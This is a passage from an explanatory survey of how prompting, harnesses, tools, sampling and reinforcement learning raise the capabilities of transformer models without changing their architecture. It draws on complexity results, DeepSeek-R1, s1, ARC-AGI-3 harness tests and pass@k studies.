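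*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is because a fixed number of circuit layers can reproduce the arithmetic in each transformer layer, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can follow five cups through lists of every length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) then calculated what written steps add.

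| Written steps for an input of *n* symbols | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L |
| About *n* | Everything a simple computer can do in about *n* steps, including following five cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A few steps add so little because a circuit can try every text the model could write in them. If *n* is 1,024 and the model writes ten tokens, each of them 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. The circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This takes many more gates but only a fixed number of extra layers. Li and colleagues used this argument in 2024 to show that about log *n* steps keep a transformer inside TC⁰, under slightly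 different assumptions about how it rounds numbers. With *n* written tokens there are 2*ⁿ* possible texts, so the argument no longer works.

The proof for longer chains works much like the cup example. The simple computer in the table is a Turing machine, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The transformer can't store the whole tape in one token, so at each step it writes down only what has changed: the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at a given place on the tape, the transformer looks back to what the machine wrote when it was last there.

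Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised transformer. It divides its attention evenly among the highest-scoring positions, each layer can rescale a selected part of its input, and the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Real models spread their attention more smoothly and use fixed-precision numbers. The idealised attention is probably not essential, because Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer proof that a transformer with the usual smooth attention can simulate any Turing machine if it can write an unlimited number of steps. Li and colleagues need only fixed precision for their main result, that a transformer can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one per gate. But they allow a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's plan built into the way it numbers positions.

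Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) also proved, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, that raising the number of chain-of-thought steps from *r* to *r*^(1+*ε*) lets transformers solve new problems for any *ε* above zero, provided that *r* is at least *n*, the input's length. For example, transformers can solve problems with *n*^1.01 steps that they cannot solve with a fixed multiple of *n* steps. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. It pads the input with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. If the extra steps added nothing at one level, padding would imply that they added nothing at higher levels either, which contradicts a known theorem about computing time.

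These results weaken one argument for a new architecture. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single pass, but a technique can remove that limit without changing the layers. However, an input of 10,000 tokens with *n*² written steps would need 100 million tokens of working, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that very long chains are probably impractical for large models.

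### Representing a procedure and learning it

The positive results all show that suitable weights exist, but training may still fail to find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that they have not shown that transformers can learn to use written steps well. The negative results are stronger in this respect, because if no weights can solve a problem, training can't find any.

Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment is a clear example. Ordinary training did not find weights that let their two-layer transformer multiply, although such weights existed. The model learned to multiply when it was trained on step-by-step working that was gradually shortened.

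Training can also find a procedure that works only for familiar cases. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually read a single event correctly but have trouble combining many, and that they learn shortcuts that fail on sequences longer than those in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that the choice of training data determines whether a model learns a general method for telling if two points in a network are connected. Chance also matters. When Li, Guo and Andreas trained models on rearrangements, some learned the reliable method and others learned the odd-or-even version. It was hard to predict which one a model would learn, although an extra training task could steer it.

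Theory is sometimes a good guide to what training can do. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the number of layers transformers needed to learn state tracking closely matched the number the theory required. But the theorems can't replace an experiment on the particular task.

They also assume that the model carries out every step perfectly. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, which is the main reason to check its work.

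### Checking and backtracking

A model checks its work by writing more text. It might test an answer in a different way, find that the results disagree, write that something has gone wrong, and start again from an earlier step. In the cup game, it could begin with the ball in position 3 and undo the swaps in reverse order. If it has made no mistakes, the ball returns to position 2. Checking makes long chains more reliable. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes in the earlier example, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. The weights stay the same, and because the check is also written text, it doesn't let the model compute anything that written steps couldn't already compute.

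People do the same when they proofread or work a sum backwards. The main difference is that a person can erase a mistake, while a model's mistake normally stays in its context (the text it can process at one time), so the model has to keep ignoring it while working from the correction.

Checking also catches only the mistakes that the check can reveal. Liu and Lee tested models on videos of three cups, and some of the models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, listed the moves before answering. Many of the listed moves never happened in the video, and the answers were no better than guesses. Rereading the list for consistency would not have helped, because each move followed sensibly from the last.

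Training a model only to predict text also gives it little incentive to check its reasoning. *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, an essay about OpenAI's early model GPT-2, points out that nothing in the model's training punished sloppy thinking or rewarded considering several hypotheses before settling on one. GPT-2 could imitate people who did these things, but only because their words were in its training text. Reinforcement learning can reward checking indirectly, since a chain of reasoning that corrects its own mistake is more likely to reach the right answer.

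### Trying many solutions and selecting one

Because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, the same model can produce many different solutions to one problem. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one correct solution, which the system then has to pick out. *NN Inner Monologue* lists several ways to combine written steps with selection, including a majority vote, a critic that ranks the attempts, and tests that run the model's code.

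Choosing the right answer from many attempts is often the harder part. If 30% of attempts reach the right answer and 40% make the same mistake, a vote among more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A checking program can do better, but it needs to be very accurate when correct solutions are rare. If 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, only about 16% of the answers it accepts will be right.

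Making many attempts also can't make up for a chain that is too short. If a model can only guess which of the five cups hides the ball, a thousand guesses will put about 200 votes on each cup. Running shallow computations in parallel increases the total computation without adding sequential steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) claims more generally that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones.

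The nearest human equivalent is a group of people who work on a problem separately and then compare answers. But a model's attempts all come from the same weights, so they are more likely to share mistakes than the answers of people with different educations. The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is therefore optimistic. Unlike a single person trying again, though, a model can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, so it doesn't get stuck on its first idea.

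### Keeping notes outside the context

A model's context has a maximum length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. For longer jobs, the harness can save some of the model's text in a file and put it back into the context later. The model or a rule in the harness has to determine what to save and when to fetch it.

In the cup game this is easy. After 5,000 swaps, the model can save a note recording that it has processed 5,000 swaps and the ball is in position 4. It can then discard its working and continue in an empty context, because nothing else about those swaps will affect the answer. Most work is harder to summarize. Someone debugging a large program may not know which of yesterday's observations will matter, and a short summary can easily leave out the one they need.

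People also keep notebooks, but they remember much of what they did without looking it up, and they become more skilled as they work. A model with fixed weights begins each new context with only its training and whatever the harness supplies, like a person with severe amnesia who depends on a diary. It may read a note about how to avoid a mistake, but if the note is missing from its context next time, the model is as likely to make the mistake as before. Notes can therefore help with the weakness in long-term memory that tests of GPT-5 found, but they don't give the model anything like a person's ability to learn from experience.

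### Calling tools

To call a tool, a model writes a request in a format that the harness recognises. The harness pauses the model, runs the program, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. A model playing the cup game could write a few lines of code to follow the ball, and the computer would run them correctly for a million swaps. The model's layers and weights again stay the same, but this time most of the computation happens outside the model.

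This is much like a person using a calculator, and has the same weakness. If the model misreads the list of swaps, the program will give an exact answer to the wrong question. The comparison is weaker when the result is unexpected. A person who asks for the weight of an apple and reads "40 kilograms" can judge that figure from having picked up apples, while a model may have to rely entirely on what it has read.

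Some systems are difficult to classify. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* proposes an "exact-state layer" so that a model with frozen weights can be part of a system that tracks states exactly. Like a tool, the layer leaves the existing model unchanged, but it is built into the system, as part of a new architecture would be, and the model doesn't have to call it. Under the working test, the layer counts as an add-on to the original model, but a developer who trained the whole system from scratch would have a new design.

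### Prompts, harnesses and training

Developers can install the same technique in three ways. The quickest is to prompt the model, either by telling it to "think step by step" or by showing it a few solved problems. In the cup game, they might tell it to write the ball's position after every swap. Anyone can do this, and it takes effect immediately, but only if the model can already follow the instruction. Even then, the model may not follow it, and the prompt stops working when the instruction leaves the context.

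A harness can make the model follow the procedure. It could show the model one swap at a time, save the position it gives and include that position in the next prompt, so the procedure doesn't depend on the model choosing to write anything down. Foundation for American Innovation's *Thinking Out Loud, or Talking in Your Head?* (2023) describes an early general example called AutoGPT, which prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to think in steps and reflect on its next actions so that it could pursue a task without a person directing every step. Developers can often connect a harness to a newer model with few changes. However, a fixed procedure can hinder the model when a problem needs a different one, and a harness for tracking cups doesn't help with writing an essay.

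The remaining way is to train the technique into the weights. Developers can fine-tune a model on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning chains that end in correct answers. They can also start with a prompt or a harness, collect the model's best results and train it on those, which *NN Inner Monologue* calls self-distillation. Liu and Lee did something similar for the cup videos, using text examples to fine-tune Molmo2, a model that could already track objects, to write down an object's path before answering. It then got more than 90% of the answers right on a test where the other models scored close to the one in three expected from guessing.

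Training takes longer and costs more than a prompt, and it can change the model's behaviour on other tasks. But the model can learn when to use a technique as well as how, so nobody has to prompt it to. With enough training, the technique may no longer be visible, as when Bai and colleagues' network multiplied without writing steps. This makes the technique harder to measure. Researchers can delete a prompt or switch off a harness and run the same model again, but to find out what training added, they need a copy of the model from before the training.

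## How much have techniques added to models of unchanged architecture?

Open models give the clearest evidence, because anyone can compare the same network before and after a change. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and detailed both the original network and the training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, then trained it with reinforcement learning, without giving it worked examples to imitate. They called the trained model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

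The training used problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. A solution earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but none for the quality of the reasoning. The training program then compared each solution's reward *r* with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

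*A = (r − mean) / standard deviation*

It made solutions with a positive *A* more likely and solutions with a negative *A* less likely. Leaving aside the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

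The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. After 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from fewer than 5 problems to more than 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers on each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

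The model also began to work differently, though nobody had directly rewarded the changes. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its results, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly and sharply. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote of an "aha moment" and started over.

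However, the model's original training text probably already contained similar reasoning. It included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select and improve, so the training may have drawn out reasoning patterns the model already had. Some of the improvement also came from allowing longer answers. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, scores and solution lengths both jumped.

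The exam took place in early 2024, months before DeepSeek released the base model, so the training text could have included the exam problems. The researchers tried to remove test questions from that text. Any that remained could have raised the score before reinforcement learning as well as after it, so a leak probably doesn't explain most of the 62-point rise. It could explain some of the rise if reinforcement learning made partly memorized solutions easier to retrieve.

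R1-Zero was much less impressive in other respects. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base model. This training added written examples and rewards for helpfulness to the reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
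| Short factual questions | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Editing code in several programming languages | 12.2% | 53.3% |

The extra training made R1 much better at following instructions and editing code, but it hardly changed the mathematics score and slightly lowered the science score. Learning to reason through checkable problems evidently did not give R1-Zero all the other skills people want from a model. But both models have the base model's architecture, so the improvement in mathematics did not require a new one.

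### Which habits make the difference?

DeepSeek's result doesn't show that checking and backtracking caused the improvement, since these habits might have been a by-product of something else. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding the habits to much smaller models before reinforcement learning began.

The researchers used Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a fair amount of trial and error. The researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to two models with about three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. Both played badly at first, but by the end of training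 Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

The researchers then had another language model count four habits in the solutions: verification (such as noticing that 8 × 35 = 280 is too high), backtracking, splitting the problem into subgoals, and backward chaining (starting from the target and working out what would produce it).

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before the reinforcement learning. Qwen's scores improved as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout. A Llama model with 70 billion weights used the habits more than the small one but still rarely backtracked, so greater size alone was not enough to produce all four.

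Qwen and Llama differ in more than their habits, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Comparing copies of Llama is better. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but made the other two less common.

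The examples might have helped only by teaching Llama to write more. To test this, the researchers made one set of examples with no reasoning and another with meaningless tokens in its place, matched in length to the real examples. With either set, Llama stayed at around 30 to 35%. Longer answers were therefore not enough, which fits the earlier finding that a row of dots doesn't help a model to reason.

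The most surprising test used examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers. Llama improved as much from these as from correct examples, which suggests that it was learning how to search for a solution to Countdown rather than learning the solutions themselves. A student could learn to check each line from someone who checks carefully but still makes a mistake at the end. Correct answers still mattered, because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only those, apart from a small bonus for format.

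All the seeding examples were Countdown problems, so Llama might have learned something useful only for that game. The researchers therefore looked for the habits in ordinary mathematical web pages and found that they were uncommon. They used another model to rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of text rich in the habits. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this copy matched Qwen. A copy trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits improved much less. The habits carried over from general mathematics to a number game. This transfer is modest, but it is more than most of the people who practised digit span achieved with consonants. The experiment did not test whether the habits would help as much in writing or everyday decisions.

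### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

A model can also learn to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of its own. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights. They collected about 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The team graded only 53.6% of the selected solutions as correct, but accepted this because they wanted to teach the reasoning process.

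They then added a technique for controlling how long the model reasons. If the model is about to stop too soon, the software blocks the marker that ends its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two *r*s in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the word and found three.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With forced longer reasoning |
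|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 500 competition mathematics problems | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the 1,000 examples. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the original model had already been exposed to a great deal of reasoning, and the examples only activated it. But another model had supplied the technique, so the 26 minutes measure how quickly one model can copy a way of reasoning and don't include the work of developing it.

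The gain from "Wait" is much less secure. On the AIME it is two extra problems out of 30, and the team found that accuracy levelled off after about six forced continuations, when the model could fall into repetitive loops. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025), the fine-tuned model sometimes switched between a right and a wrong answer each time "Wait" appeared. In three further runs of four other models, a first "Wait" left the answer unchanged in 70 to 99% of cases. Wu argues that accuracy rises smoothly with longer reasoning mostly because the reasoning at the low end was cut short. A model that has to answer halfway through a solution will do worse, but this doesn't show that it would do better with more time than it normally takes.

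Wu's starting scores also show how uncertain these small tests are. The original Qwen model averaged 13.3% on the same AIME problems, half the score reported in *s1*, apparently because the prompt and the software's way of picking tokens differed. The gap between the two scores is twice as large as the gain from "Wait". Fine-tuning improved the model's score relative to either baseline.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similar result from forcing Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that already reasons at length, to continue reasoning up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem on average, but its accuracy stopped rising well before that limit. R1-Zero did better with longer reasoning because its training had taught it how to use the extra tokens.

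### Converting improvements into training compute

A rise from 27% to 50% on one test and from 84% to 93% on another can't be compared directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common measure. If a technique lets a model trained with compute *C* match one trained with compute *C′*, the gain is

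*C′ / C*

They ran no experiments and worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound on a technique's benefit. For example, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A model with about 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the judge rated highest. This system outperformed a model with 175 billion weights that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

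Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than 5, and many were worth more than 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
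| Selecting the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Searching through many possible actions with an agent called LATS | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, with human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions, but nothing on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

These numbers describe models from 2023 and earlier, and Davidson and colleagues placed little confidence in any single estimate. The largest ones can be especially misleading. Suppose a model with *R* times as much training compute scores *d* points higher, and that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A technique that adds *g* points then has a gain of

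*R^(g/d)*

In one of their examples, 200 times as much compute added 20 points and a technique added 8, so the technique was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4,800. A huge gain may therefore mainly reflect how little larger models improved on the test. By this method, careful fine-tuning and a majority vote were together equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.2 million on one mathematics test. The researchers thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

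Separate gains probably don't multiply either. Chains of thought and choosing among 100 solutions both reduce mistakes in reasoning, so whichever is applied second has fewer mistakes left to correct. Their combined gain is therefore probably smaller than the product of their figures in the table, which is at least 234. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns of this kind but found too little data to measure them.

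In one case they describe, the developers of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion weights. The model solved 6.7% of problems at the start, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% after each addition. The fourth and fifth techniques produced nearly all of the improvement, and three of the others were followed by slightly lower scores. The small differences could be chance, but it would clearly be a mistake to treat each technique as a separate gain and multiply the six together.

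Techniques can work against each other. Showing a model a few solved problems produced a gain of over 26 on one language test in the 2023 survey. Guo and colleagues report that doing this with R1 consistently makes it perform worse, and they recommend describing the problem without examples. R1 had already learned a way to approach problems in training, and the examples probably interfered with it.

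A more recent estimate covers the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length, on tests of science and competition mathematics. OpenAI hasn't published either model's architecture, so some of this gain could have come from other changes. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence that a model can improve without a new architecture, but it doesn't express the gain in terms of compute.

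For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI researchers also measured such gains by experiment. They applied several improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and compared the compute needed to predict text equally well. They wanted to know whether some methods help large models more than small ones. If so, a gain measured at one size can't be assumed to hold at another. The same applies to prompts and tools, since in the 2023 survey larger models often gained more from chains of thought.

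### The same model in two harnesses

The software around a model can make as much difference as further training. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and observing the results. People can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything isn't a good strategy.

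In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games outside its public set with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
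| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The Standard harness is deliberately plain and works the same way for every company's models. It lets the model carry notes from one turn to the next, but the model has to select what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part so the model can still use it.

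OpenAI had explained the importance of these features two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model still received its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

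Astra's best scores differed by 37 points. Because the weights and architecture were the same for both, the comparison is unusually clean, even though outsiders don't know what the architecture is. The adapter is an add-on by the working test.

It is less clear how much of the 37 points to count as a new ability. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to depend on. An engineer who forgot the morning's plans every few minutes would also do badly, and would improve greatly once that memory was restored. ARC Prize replies that a future general AI should manage by deciding for itself which notes to keep. That is a fair point about generality, since people can usually adapt to an awkward way of working. But the adapter's score is more informative about what Astra can do in practice.

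The model still matters a great deal. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games when its reasoning was kept and the history was condensed, so those features alone weren't enough for a near-perfect score. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether Astra improved through new training, greater size or a different architecture.

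Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports an even larger effect from a harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 99.95% with Strands' software, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This result deserves less weight than ARC Prize's tests of Astra because Strands was testing its own product.

However the credit should be divided, these are small games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says Astra's result is real progress towards generalization but doesn't make Astra a general intelligence.

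### Where extra machinery added little

More elaborate harnesses don't always help. ARC Prize also runs a competition in which entrants build their own systems for the same games under a tight limit on computing. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry built on a template for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The entrant had added extra components, but the highest-scoring run had all of them switched off. The entrant also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard, so an improvement on those games could easily disappear in the official test.

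Astra's scores show a similar pattern. In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added more than 27 points. In the adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning, the same change added only about two, because the model was already close to a perfect score. A developer who tested the two improvements separately and added the gains together would badly overestimate their combined effect.

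Extra time also helps on some tasks much more than others. *Timely Machine* (2026) reports that models with larger time budgets clearly did better in interactive games, where they could keep exploring. On machine-learning tasks, time had little direct relationship to results, because the first few rounds of code often determined the final score.

### What the techniques cost to run

Adding a technique usually costs much less than training a new model, but running costs vary widely. A model that writes ten times as many tokens costs roughly ten times as much per answer. The compute-equivalent gain counts only training, so it excludes these running costs.

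The system that chose among 100 school mathematics solutions shows how much this can matter. Using the usual approximations for computing costs, and assuming about 200 tokens per solution, training its small model took as much compute as writing 4.5 billion answers. The larger model took 26 times as much to train, and would cost about 26 times as much per answer. But the technique made each of the small model's answers 200 times as expensive. The larger model would therefore recover its extra training cost after about

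*(25 × 4.5 billion) / (200 − 26) ≈ 650 million answers*

Someone with a few thousand difficult problems would do much better with the technique, but a company answering hundreds of millions of questions a week would soon be better off with the larger, slightly less accurate model.

Reinforcement learning costs more up front than a prompt, though perhaps less than people initially assumed. *How far can reasoning models scale*, from Epoch AI, cites an estimate that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens in R1's reinforcement learning, at about 20% of the cost of training the base model. The settings that Guo and colleagues published for R1-Zero allow at most about 210 billion tokens, even if every solution had reached the maximum length. If R1's training was similar, its reinforcement learning probably cost closer to 2% of what the base model did. The company also pays more each time someone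 uses the model, because long solutions cost more than short ones.

A better harness can reduce token use and running time as well as improve the score. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast, because it no longer had to work out the same game again.

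## Do techniques extend general ability or draw out what a model already has?

DeepSeek's researchers thought that reinforcement learning might have drawn out reasoning patterns that R1-Zero's base model already had. If so, the add-on claim has a limit, because a technique that only draws out existing ability can work quickly but stops helping once the model is using all of it. To go further, developers would need a better base model or other methods. One way to look for hidden ability is to give the base model far more attempts than usual.

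### Pass@k

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 20% of attempts and the harder one on 1%. After training, it solves the easier one on 90% of attempts but the harder one on 0.01%, perhaps because it now nearly always starts with a method that suits the easier problem.

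| Attempts (*k*) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 54.8% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the base model with one attempt, but far lower with 1,000. If training had left the success rate on the harder problem at 1%, pass@1 would have risen just as much and pass@1000 would have stayed near 100%. In either case, the trained model can't do anything that the base model couldn't.

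Researchers don't know the true success rates, so they estimate them. They draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains only wrong ones. One correct attempt in ten, for example, gives a pass@5 of 50%.

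### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. They also tested models on programming and on questions about pictures. On some tests, they generated 1,024 attempts per problem.

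The trained models were ahead when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training on those problems and on 821 similar new ones.

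| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall in pass@256 is small, and three of the five other training algorithms tested produced a pass@256 slightly above the base model's on the new problems. It is therefore safer to summarize the result as no improvement than as a loss, at least for short training.

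The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's attempts on solution paths that the base model already had. They think this is partly because the model learns only from its own attempts, which rarely differ much from what it already does.

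Their other argument uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave the tokens probabilities *p₁* to *p_T*, the perplexity is

*exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T)*

A perplexity of 2 means that predicting each token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely tokens. On two AIME problems, the base model could predict the trained model's solutions about as well as its own most typical ones.

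This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the perplexity is about 1.11. If ten of those probabilities fall to 1%, the perplexity rises only to about 1.16, but the base model would produce all ten tokens about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@*k* also counts right answers that a model reached by bad reasoning. Even on the AIME, where one random guess almost never succeeds, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model does not guess at random, so we can infer little about its actual scores from this figure, but it shows that a success at large *k* can be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

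To address this problem, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and found a similar pattern in the curves. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On the school arithmetic test, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, but the curves also crossed on the programming tests, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

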